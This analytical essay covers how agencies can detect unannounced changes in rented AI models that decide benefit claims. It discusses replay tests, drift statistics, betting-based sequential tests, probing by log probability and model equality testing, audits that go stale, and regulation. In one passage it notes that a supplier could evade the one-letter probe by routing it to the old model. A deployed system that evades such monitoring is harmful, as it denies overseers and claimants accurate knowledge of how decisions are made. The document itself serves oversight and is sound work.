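Ministers can't approve every spelling correction, so an agency needs to set out who approves which changes. It could let technical staff make edits that leave every answer in the reference set unchanged, and require a senior official's approval for the rest. Changes that alter what the law means in practice would need more than that approval, and Caputo's proposal to treat some model updates as amendments to the rule would fit here. None of these arrangements covers a change the supplier makes without telling the agency.

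## How can a change in behaviour be detected?

Suppose the supplier of the housing office's AI agent replaces the underlying model overnight without telling anyone. The next day's letters look much like the previous day's, and most of the decisions are probably the same. To find out whether any have changed, the office can give the agent claims that it decided before the replacement and compare the answers. For this, the office needs a reference set of claims and the old version's answers to them.

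### Replaying old cases

The *disagreement rate* between two versions is the share of cases that they decide differently, however they word the letters. Some decisions would have differed even without an update. The agent approved the invented housing claim in only 90% of runs, so the old version sometimes disagrees with itself. To correct for this, the office runs each version more than once and subtracts the average rate at which a version contradicts its own answers. If the old version approves a claim with probability $p$ and the new one with probability $q$, what remains is

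$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{old against new}}-\underbrace{\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{average self-disagreement}}=(p-q)^2.$$

If each version decides a claim the same way on every run, the result is 1 if the decision has flipped and 0 if it hasn't. If every claim is like this, the average over the reference set is the share of claims whose outcome changed. But squaring makes partial shifts look small. If approvals of the woman's claim fall from 90% of runs to 60%, her chance of a refusal quadruples, but the formula gives only 0.09.

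For close cases like hers, the office should compare the approval rates directly. About 32 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 60%, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs of each. The office must already have the old version's runs on file, because the supplier may have withdrawn that version by then.

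How many cases the set needs depends on how rare a change the office wants to catch. If an update flips 1% of decisions, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen cases include at least one of them is

$$1-0.99^n,$$

which reaches 95% at 299 cases. For a change that affects one claim in a thousand, the number is 2,995. These figures assume a system that repeats itself perfectly. If each version contradicts itself on 2% of cases, 299 cases will produce about six differences by chance, and one more will not stand out. An office that only counted differences would need about 1,400 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 3%. Rerunning the few cases that differ, as described above, is much cheaper.

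Žatuchin recommends using a small pilot to decide how many times to run each case. His rule is $4R/V$ runs per case, where $R$ is the variance between runs of the same case and $V$ is the variance between cases. An earlier version of the paper gave fixed numbers, which he withdrew because some of the results behind them had come from synthetic data. The corrected rule follows from standard measurement theory, but his data all concern brand recommendations. He is also affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method.

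A random sample often misses changes that affect a small group. If one claim in a thousand involves money held for a relative, 299 random cases will probably include none, so the office should write such test cases itself. These should include both eligible and ineligible people, to show whether the system has become more lenient or stricter. An agent that had started approving everyone would get a perfect score on a set that contained only eligible people.

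### What the 2023 GPT-4 study measured

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a comparison that made news in July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of two OpenAI models the same questions on mathematics, medicine, programming and other subjects. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. On a counting problem, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between the two versions.

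Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, found a flaw in the prime-number test. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that all 500 numbers in it were primes. By their account, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the score fell even though both versions were guessing. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

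Chen and colleagues now report results for a mixed set of 500 primes and 500 composites, on which the March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%. The June version called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on a balanced set. Always giving the same answer could not produce 84%, so the March version was doing more than guessing.

The researchers had asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 gave it in March, in answers averaging 638 characters, but in June its answers averaged four characters. When the researchers left out the request for reasoning, even the March version got only 59.6% right. Most of the decline therefore came from GPT-4 no longer working through the problem when asked.

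This supports the more general objection, in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that a model's capability is different from its behaviour. A model acquires its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training that its developer doesn't repeat. Later adjustments heavily affect how it responds to a particular request. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, and that people needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

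The objection is a good one for someone choosing a model, but it helps little in a benefits office, where the instructions stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. If the agent refuses a claimant because it no longer checks the sister's letter, the claimant is no better off because the model could still have checked it. But the distinction affects the repair, since the office can keep the model if rewriting the instructions brings the old decisions back. The protocol of Camuffo and colleagues, which varies the prompts as well as repeating the runs, would help to show whether the model has lost the ability or only needs different instructions.

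OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions separately, so the study did not catch an unannounced change. Catching one requires putting the same questions to the system at regular intervals. *ChatLog* (2023), an early example, recorded ChatGPT's answers to fixed questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals.

### Watching live decisions

A replay uses stored files, so it can't show that a tax register has started to record income differently or that more self-employed people are applying. The office has to look at its current decisions for that.

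Analysts often do so with the *population stability index*, which compares how cases are distributed over categories in two periods:

$$\sum_i (\text{new share}_i-\text{old share}_i)\,\ln\frac{\text{new share}_i}{\text{old share}_i}.$$

By custom, a value of 0.1 sets off an alarm. Suppose the approval rate falls from 60% to 57%, so that refusals rise from 40% to 43%. The index is

$$(-0.03)\ln\frac{0.57}{0.60}+0.03\ln\frac{0.43}{0.40}\approx0.004.$$

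That value is far below the alarm threshold, yet the change means 3,000 fewer approvals per 100,000 claims. The approval rate would have to fall to about 44% before the index reached 0.1. The customary threshold can also cause false alarms. If an office sorts claims into ten categories and has only 100 claims in each period, chance alone produces an average value of roughly 0.18. The index measures how far apart two distributions are, but it doesn't account for the number of cases in them or the effect of a refusal on a family.

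Žatuchin also uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for scores and payments, which have no natural categories. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of claims had a risk score below 0.2 last month and 38% do now, the gap at that point is eight percentage points. The test then compares the largest gap with what chance would produce in samples of that size.

For a simple approval rate, an ordinary sample-size calculation is more useful than the index. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each period needs about

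$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 60% to 57%, the answer is about 4,200 cases per period. An office that decides 1,000 claims a week would need a little over four weeks of decisions before the change and as many after it. Half the fall takes about four times as many cases.

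A fall in approvals doesn't show that the system has changed. Both columns on the right below produce the same overall rate.

| | Before | Applicants changed | System changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' share of claims | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Self-employed people's share of claims | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| Employees approved | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Self-employed people approved | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| **All claims approved** | **60%** | **57%** | **57%** |

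To separate the two explanations, the office can apply each group's new approval rate to the old mix of applicants. The overall rate returns to 60% if only the applicants have changed, but stays at 57% if the system now treats self-employed people more harshly. This works only for characteristics that the office has recorded. If it has not recorded how hard earnings are to document, the arrival of freelancers with harder-to-document earnings would look like a change in the system.

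Replaying old claims avoids that problem, because the applicants in them can't change. If March's claims still get the same answers as they did in March, the agent has probably not changed, and the cause lies in the new claims or the data that came with them. If the office has kept the old version of the agent, it can also run September's claims through that version, in case the update affects only a kind of claim that did not exist in March.

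The approval rate can stay the same even when a system's behaviour changes. If the system wrongly refuses 500 more people after an update and wrongly approves 500 more, the total number of approvals does not change. To detect these errors, the office would need to know which decisions were correct, which requires an official to work out the answers independently.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

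Most tests allow a 5% chance of a false alarm each time somebody uses them. If an office runs twelve independent monthly tests on a system that never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx46\%.$$

Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may stop taking them seriously. The office could divide the 5% by twelve and use a much stricter test each month, but it would need about 7,400 cases per period instead of 4,200 to detect the same fall in approvals, and it would have used up the full 5% by December.

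Statisticians have developed sequential tests, which allow an office to check after every decision. One kind works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who suspects that the approval rate has fallen from 60% to 57%. She starts with 1 euro and bets all her money on each decision before she sees it. An approval multiplies her money by 0.95 and a refusal multiplies it by 1.075. If the rate is still 60%, the game is fair, because on average her money is multiplied by

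$$0.60\times0.95+0.40\times1.075=1.$$

The office raises the alarm when she has 20 euros. In a fair game, her chance of ever getting there is at most one in 20, however long she plays. If more than one gambler in 20 reached 20 euros and stopped, the gamblers' average wealth would exceed the euro they started with, which a fair game doesn't allow. So the office can check as often as it likes and still keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

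If the rate has fallen to 57%, the gambler reaches 20 euros after about 1,600 decisions on average, which takes less than two weeks. She needs far fewer cases than the ordinary test partly because she treats the old rate as known, looks only for a fall, and has guessed the size of the fall correctly. In practice, nobody knows the size in advance.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this by letting earlier results determine the size of the next bet. Their gambler looks for unequal treatment of two groups. In each round she sees one decision from each group, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and her money is multiplied by

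$$1+\lambda\,(\text{decision for group A}-\text{decision for group B}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the bet. With $\lambda=0.3$, she gains 30% when the office approves an employee and refuses a self-employed person, and loses 30% when it does the reverse. If the approval rates are 65% and 50%, she reaches 20 euros after about 130 pairs on average. Equal approval rates may be the wrong standard if the groups differ in need, so the researchers also allow comparisons among eligible people only.

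They tried the method on data about credit, health insurance and the American population, and compared it with ordinary tests on successive batches of cases. Without a correction for repeated testing, the ordinary tests sometimes gave an earlier warning, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. With a correction, they were generally slower than the betting test. The method can detect a change in either the model or the population, but the office can't use it to determine which of them changed.

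In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) add a distinction between harmful and harmless changes. If layoffs bring in different applicants but the agent still decides their claims correctly, the office has no reason to intervene. Their test therefore tracks the error rate, and the office must say in advance how large an increase it will tolerate.

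Suppose officials check 1,000 of the agent's decisions before launch and find 40 errors. The true error rate could be somewhat higher than 4%, so the office takes a cautious upper limit of, say, 6% and decides to tolerate two more percentage points. After launch, officials keep checking a random sample of decisions, and after each batch the office calculates a lower limit for the current error rate. The alarm goes off when this lower limit passes 8%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that stay valid however often the office recalculates them, and one way to construct such limits is by betting.

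In one of their experiments, a program that read handwritten digits received distorted images. Most of the distortions did not consistently push errors past the tolerance, but moving the digit within the picture did, even though this looks like the mildest distortion to a person. An official who skims the new claims and finds nothing odd therefore has little evidence that the agent is handling them well.

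The test needs correct answers, which may arrive weeks after the decision. The delay before an alarm also grows as the harm gets smaller, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) sets out. Averaging causes a less obvious delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, and Podkopaev and Ramdas do the same when conditions keep shifting. If the agent is wrong in 4% of cases for a year and then in 10%, that average will take another two years to reach 8%, and it would take longer still if the earlier error rate had been lower.

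The office can solve most of this by starting a new test every month, keeping the earlier ones running, and responding to whichever raises an alarm first. If each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged system would run for at least 20 months on average before one occurred, according to a result that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite.

### Testing a model on someone else's computers

All the checks so far use the office's decisions. An office that rents a model can also test whether the supplier is still running the same one. It does this by sending requests and studying the answers, because it can't inspect the model's weights.

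Model equality testing compares two collections of answers to the same prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar two answers are by lining them up and counting the positions where they have the same word piece or character. They then calculate

$$\text{similarity within old}+\text{similarity within new}-2\times\text{similarity between old and new}.$$

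If both collections come from the same model, the result is close to zero. The formula follows the same logic as subtracting a version's disagreement with itself. When there are only two possible answers and similarity means a simple match, it gives exactly $2(p-q)^2$. To test whether a result is larger than chance would produce, the tester mixes the two collections, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the result for each split.

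The old collection can come from the same service on an earlier date. If the developer has published the model's weights, the office can also generate the collection independently to check whether the supplier was running the advertised model from the start.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the method could detect watermarking, or the rounding of a model's weights to fewer digits to save money, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In the median case, it detected the change 77.4% of the time. It detected a mild form of this rounding much less often, but almost never missed a switch to a completely different model. It also detected small amounts of further training. Training a model only on computer code changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia, so an update meant for programmers could plausibly affect a benefits letter too.

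In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's openly available Llama models. They found that 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Some were further from the original than a different company's model would have been. Even with the most expensive service, each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of one of the companies tested, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.)

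A detectable difference is not necessarily harmful. On programming problems, services with more unusual answers also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow" services, which claim to provide well-known models outside the official channels, and found that one service's supposed GPT-5 gave answers distinguishable from those of the real model. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

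*Log-probability tracking* requires far less testing than comparing decisions and is often more sensitive. Some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities the model computes for the next word or part of a word. These numbers can change long before the answers do. Suppose the agent's probability of approving a claim falls from 90% to 88%. An office that saw only the decisions would need about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, but a few runs might be enough if it could read the probabilities.

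In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one word piece in reply. The log probabilities reported for the possible replies vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so they repeat the request several times and average the value for each reply. They then compare the averages from two periods, again using random splits to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

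To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. Their method gave an altered version a higher score than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, against 67% for model equality testing and 88% for a set of algebra questions. It could detect a single step of further training, or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. All the methods had difficulty detecting training with LoRA, a popular technique that makes very small changes to a model's weights. At the prices of the time, a year of hourly requests would cost 14 cents, compared with 146 dollars for model equality testing and 332 dollars for the algebra questions. Cost matters because a separate project that ran a broader benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days at 5 dollars a day.

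Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per service per year. Nobody could confirm them. Two companies replied that they couldn't share details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two didn't reply. All but three of the suspected changes involved open models, whose users might have expected the service to stay the same because the weights are published. The researchers found no suspected changes in the 19 OpenAI services they followed.

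The method works only if the supplier reports log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. A supplier could also hide a change by recognising the letter "x" and sending it to the old model. The method can miss changes that affect only later parts of an answer, such as how soon the model stops writing. New computer hardware alone may trigger an alarm, and the method doesn't identify the cause.

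A model can also stay the same while the agent's decisions change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue for evaluating the whole deployed system, including the documents it retrieves, its memory, and the rules that send a request to one model or another. They want operators to report how behaviour drifts across updates. An office that tested only the supplier's model would miss the effect of its own new guidance document, so it still needs to run complete claims through the whole system.

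### A plan for one benefits office

The housing office decides 1,000 claims a week with a rented model, and each run of the agent costs 50 cents. Before launch, it builds a reference set of 800 cases. Six hundred are a random sample of past claims. If a change affects one claim in 200, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim. Officials write the other 200 cases to cover rare situations, including 20 about money held for relatives. The office runs every case ten times and keeps the answers. Officials also work out the correct decision for each case from the statute.

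| Check | When | What starts an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| One-letter request to the supplier's model | Every hour | Log probabilities move well outside their usual range |
| Replay of the 800 reference cases | Monthly, after any alarm, and before the office changes its instructions | A decision stays different when staff rerun the case |
| Betting tests on approvals, for employees and self-employed people | After every decision, with new tests each month | Either stake grows fortyfold |
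| Officials decide 50 random claims without seeing the agent's answer | Every week | The error rate exceeds the tolerated level |

There are two betting tests, so each uses a threshold of fortyfold rather than twentyfold growth to keep their combined chance of a false alarm at 5%. If the supplier doesn't report log probabilities, the office can use model equality testing once a week instead.

Suppose May's replacement model starts to count relatives' money as the claimant's own, and that this affects 1% of claims, or ten people a week. The hourly request would probably reveal a new model within a day or two. That alarm leads to a replay, which costs 400 euros, and the model decides most of the 20 cases about relatives' money wrongly. The office can then return claims of this kind to officials and reopen the refusals made since the date of the change.

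Without the hourly request, the monthly replay would catch the error a few weeks later. Tracking the approval rate would take much longer. Even a single betting test designed to detect a fall from 60% to 59% would need about 14,000 decisions on average, and by then the agent would have wrongly refused about 140 people. The officials' weekly reviews would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly refused claim within six weeks, though a reviewer might take the first one for an isolated mistake.

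If layoffs bring in more self-employed applicants instead, the hourly request and the replay will show nothing unusual. The approval rate will fall overall but hold steady within each group. However, the agent may now be getting more of the claims it handles badly. The weekly reviews can show whether this is happening. If it is, the office could send self-employed people's claims to officials until someone has improved the agent's instructions.

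An error that was present at launch, like Robodebt's averaging, would not set off any of the alarms for change. The office could find it only while preparing the reference set or in the weekly reviews, and only if the officials doing this work use the statute rather than the agent's instructions. At 40 euros a claim, the reviews cost 104,000 euros a year, far more than the other checks, so a manager is likely to cut them first.

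## How long does an audit stay valid, and who has to repeat it?

The housing office may run its own monthly checks, but ministers, courts and claimants usually depend on an audit by someone else. That audit may be a year old, and the supplier may have changed the model since.

### One test, repeated over 13 months

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated an audit to see how much its results changed. Language models played a venture capitalist who reads a short pitch for a new company and decides whether and how much to invest. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. The 36 names suggested men and women of six origins, and each founder had studied either at an elite university, such as Harvard, or at a less famous one in the same country. Facchini repeated every combination 25 times, so testing one model on one pitch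 took 5,400 requests. The test ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all.

The first round covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs. Together AI, a hosting company, had withdrawn DeepSeek's model from the service Facchini had used to access it. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name.

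The prompts stayed exactly the same between rounds. On the original pitch, every model favoured graduates of elite universities in every round, but GPT-4.1's average advantage for them fell from about 17,000 euros to 13,000. Relative to the spread of its investments, the advantage was still about four fifths of its original size. A preference for founders with French names over those with white American names disappeared.

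The fall in the elite advantage is too large to attribute to chance if every request counts as a separate observation. But requests about the same founder resemble one another, and when Facchini treated the 36 names as the sample, no single change was statistically significant. The nine effects in the audit, taken together, did differ between the two years, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in 200 tries. So there is good evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of preferences changed, but much weaker evidence that any one preference did.

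Facchini distinguishes two ways a rented model can change. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but serves it differently, for example with new default settings or on other computers. Anthropic did this in July 2026 when it brought back Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, as Google did in October when it began to answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Version drift can also be accidental. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recount in *Test Before You Deploy* that faults at Anthropic in 2025 misrouted up to 16% of requests for one of its models. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kind of drift changed GPT-4.1.

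An agency can prepare for product drift if the provider announces a date. Facchini read the public documents of six companies and found that they promise between zero and six months' notice for established models. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months, but each gave only three for its model in the study. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. These were public terms, and a government may be able to negotiate better ones. For version drift, the documents rarely gave a date.

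An audit of DeepSeek's old model would be a poor guide to its replacement. The old model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about 30,000 euros more. With the new model, the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to 9,400 euros. An auditor who remeasured only the amounts would have reported a large improvement. A benefits auditor who checked the size of payments but not the refusals could make the same mistake.

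Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias but that an audit result applies only to one model on one date, and therefore recommends testing a provider's successive models for the same bias. The study is a preprint, and Facchini settled on the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. It concerns private investment, so applying it to public decisions is an inference. The findings about retirement and notice are the most applicable, because an agency that rents a model through the same service loses access on the same day as other customers. The finding about bias is less certain to apply. All the companies' models may have learned to favor Harvard from similar texts, but a tendency to count a sister's funeral money as savings could be specific to one version.

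### Amsterdam's corrected model

An audit can also become outdated when the model hasn't changed. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation, a first screening that caseworkers had always done. The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations and scored applicants on 15 facts, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender or nationality.

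Amsterdam took unusual care over fairness, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city consulted outside experts, tested for bias and sought advice from a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who objected to the whole project. It chose to measure fairness by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an investigation can involve demands for bank statements and even a home visit.

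The first version failed that standard. In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports explains that the developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western nationals who deserved an investigation and non-Western nationals who did not, and less weight to everyone else. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city cited its bias analysis as an advantage of the new approach.

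From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on real applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, roughly the opposite of the first version's bias. It led to more investigations than the caseworkers' screening had, but was hardly better at finding applications with something wrong. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 on a consultancy.

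Nobody had replaced the model or changed how it was served, so neither kind of drift explains the result. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in 2021. The training cases also did not represent ordinary applications well, since more than half had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of recipients. This helps explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why its bias reversed.

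Chance may account for some of the reversal. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher would mean it wrongly flagged 18.3% of the women. A model that treated both sexes alike would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The city was right not to certify its model as fair, but a longer pilot might have shown a smaller bias.

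Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no current human decisions to compare it with. Without that comparison, it would be hard to tell a fault in the model from a change in the applicants.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so stopping the model did not give applicants a fair process. But the city had at least repeated its test under real conditions while the model was still easy to withdraw.

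### Who has to check again

Four sets of rules have quite different requirements for repeat checks. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI in American federal agencies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. New York City's Local Law 144 governs software that employers use to select candidates for jobs or promotion. It doesn't cover public benefits, but it is the best-known example of a fixed interval between checks.

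| | Who checks | How often | What triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The system's maker; the public body using it monitors its operation | Continuous monitoring, with no fixed date for a full reassessment | A "substantial modification" |
| M-25-21 | The agency using the system | Periodically, at intervals the agency chooses | Signs of harm, or of a change in the system, its data or its use |
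| Canada's directive | The department using the system, with peer review of higher-impact systems before launch | On a schedule the department sets | A change in what the system does or covers |
| Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Every year | Only the end of the year |

New York's rule is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can read the date on the audit, but it fits rented models worst. If the law had applied to Facchini's four models, an audit from September 2025 would have remained valid until September 2026, by which time three of them were gone. An employer that switched to a completely different tool would need a new audit, but a supplier's update to the same tool would not by itself require one.

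The American memorandum, M-25-21, and the Canadian directive both account for change, but they leave the timing to the body that wants to use the system. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced was stricter, requiring a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification. M-25-21 requires review only "periodically", and an agency that is losing expert staff may rarely do it.

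The AI Act's duties are the most detailed, but they don't apply to public benefits until December 2027. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and both its maker and the body using it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a claimant who appeals late, unless another law requires the body to keep its files longer. The system must also perform consistently at an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life. A maker could meet that duty even if the errors moved from one group to another.

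The Act requires makers of AI systems to follow a plan for *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs after they have sold it. They must repeat the full assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that alters the system's purpose, or one that affects compliance with the Act and that they did not foresee in the first assessment. For benefits systems, the maker normally does the assessment itself, so no outsider audits the result. A maker might also describe future model updates in its first assessment, then argue that it foresaw them and need not repeat the assessment.

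There is another gap when the maker of a system rents the model from another company. Facchini points out that the maker must monitor the finished system, but the other company decides when to change the model. Facchini finds no required notice period for such changes in the Act, and the maker can't reassess a change it doesn't know about.

### Caputo's dossier, trigger and deference

Caputo's proposal is the most complete of those for American law. An agency already has to compile a record of the evidence and reasons behind a decision, which a court can examine. He would add a *Model and System Dossier* for any AI system the agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe what the system does, which data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, and how much an official actually reviews. It would also contain a monitoring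 plan with thresholds for action, a log of every change, the names of the responsible officials, and the limits the supplier's contract imposes. Someone who lost a benefit could challenge a weak dossier in court, for example because the agency had ignored a known fault.

The *material-model-change trigger* determines when an update needs more than a log entry. Caputo would look at whether the update substantially alters the outcomes, the facts that drive them, the effect on particular groups or the basic design of the model. If so, the agency would have to revise the dossier, notify the public and explain what it expects to happen. If the update in effect changes the rule the agency applies, it would have to amend the rule through the ordinary procedure, which includes public comment.

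Whether an update triggers notice depends largely on where the agency sets the threshold. If the housing office gives notice only when approvals move by two percentage points, an update like May's, which wrongly refused 1% of claimants over relatives' money, would stay below the threshold. The office would detect it only through the test for changed reasoning or affected groups, and only if its reference set included such claims.

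His third proposal, *deference to audit*, gives agencies a reason to cooperate. A court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a proper dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation. A challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw. Judges would be more suspicious of an agency that had skipped the audit. The auditors would work inside the agency, in outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and, for the systems with the greatest effect, in a central review office.

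This is better than asking judges to evaluate a neural network, but if the presumption outlasts the model that was audited, a court could end up protecting a system that nobody has tested. The presumption should therefore lapse at each material change until the agency has repeated the relevant tests. Caputo writes that his dossier helps only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, it adds another layer of paperwork to a government that already has too much procedure.

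### Refusing or avoiding an update

Programmers can catch problems sooner by testing an update before the office uses it. Chishti and colleagues propose that the customer write down the behaviour it needs, group its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and set a minimum score for each group. An automatic check then blocks any update that scores below the minimum in any group. Without separate scores, a large gain on simple claims could hide a loss on hardship claims.

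A small trial tested the idea on seven Claude models, with each of 25 programming tasks run three to five times by hand. The models performed consistently well on some kinds of task, but their results varied more on others, such as producing data in a strict format. One piece of database code that passed every test one day failed a test the next, although the model's name was the same. The trial shows that the method can find changes, but not how many it misses. The researchers had no principled way to set the minimum scores.

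A very strict gate will hold back good updates too. Suppose the housing office requires the right answer on all 800 of its reference cases, and a new model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance that it passes is

$$0.999^{800}\approx45\%.$$

The office should rerun the failed cases before it rejects the model, and reserve a requirement of no failures for a few grave errors.

A gate also requires a fallback while the new model is being tested. If the supplier offers the new model under a new name, the office can keep using the old one until the tests are finished. If the supplier changes the model behind the same name, the office can only stop using it. A contract could help by fixing the version and requiring the supplier to announce changes in how it serves the model and to keep both the old and new models available for several months. Caputo would add rights to audit the system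 and to move to another supplier. GPT-4.1 shows the limits of fixing a version by name alone, because Facchini requested the same dated version both times.

The surest way to control changes is to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on the government's own computers. As first issued in 2019, Canada's directive similarly required departments using proprietary software to obtain and keep every released version. An agency can do that with downloaded weights, but hardly with a model offered only over the internet.

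Keeping control of the model costs more than renting it. If servers, electricity and two engineers cost 400,000 euros a year, an office that decides 52,000 claims a year would pay about 7.70 euros a claim, compared with 50 cents for the rented model. If ten offices of that size could share the same machines, the cost would fall to 77 cents a claim. A shared national service therefore makes more sense than a separate one for each office, although a mistake in it would affect ten times as many people.

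Freezing a model has other drawbacks. The model keeps its old errors, and people who want to cheat have longer to learn its weaknesses. The office keeps using it while better models become available. Engineers still have to repair security faults in the surrounding software, and those repairs can change the answers too. An unchanged model can also perform differently on new applicants, as Amsterdam found, so the office still has to repeat its tests.

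### Sixty days' notice and 20,000 claims

Suppose the housing office has 20,000 claims pending when its supplier announces that it will retire the model in 60 days, which is the notice Anthropic promises in its documentation. The office completes 1,000 claims a week, so it will decide about 8,600 before the deadline. The other 11,400 people applied while the old model was in use, but the new model will decide their claims unless there is a special arrangement.

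The office first runs 1,000 pending claims through both models, which costs 1,000 euros. Suppose the models disagree on 30. Officials work out the right answers from the statute and find that the new model is right in 18 cases and the old one in 12. The new model is more accurate overall, but if the office switched to it for all 11,400 claims, it would wrongly decide about 137 that the old model would have got right. Ten of the 12 new errors involve money held for relatives, so officials can rewrite the instructions or decide claims of that kind themselves. If they rewrite the instructions, they need to test them on fresh claims, because instructions adjusted to fit the first 1,000 may work only on those.

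If the 18 cases that the old model got wrong are typical, it also wrongly decided about 940 of the 52,000 claims it handled last year. The office should look for the people who made those claims while it can still run the old model on their files.

For the pending claims, the fairest plan is to use both models while both are available. The computers can process far more than 1,000 claims a week, but correspondence with claimants and the officials' checks limit the pace. So the office can store both models' answers now and send the decisions later, provided nothing in the file changes.

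Suppose 16,000 files are complete by day 50. Running them all through both models costs 16,000 euros. If the models disagree on 3%, officials decide those 480 claims for another 19,200 euros. Having officials decide all 16,000 would cost 640,000 euros. The comparison won't catch mistakes that both models make, but two people who applied on the same day then go through the same procedure, even if one hears back in week three and the other in week 15. The remaining 4,000 claims, which still lack documents, go to the new model once it has passed the tests, or to an official if they involve a relative's money.

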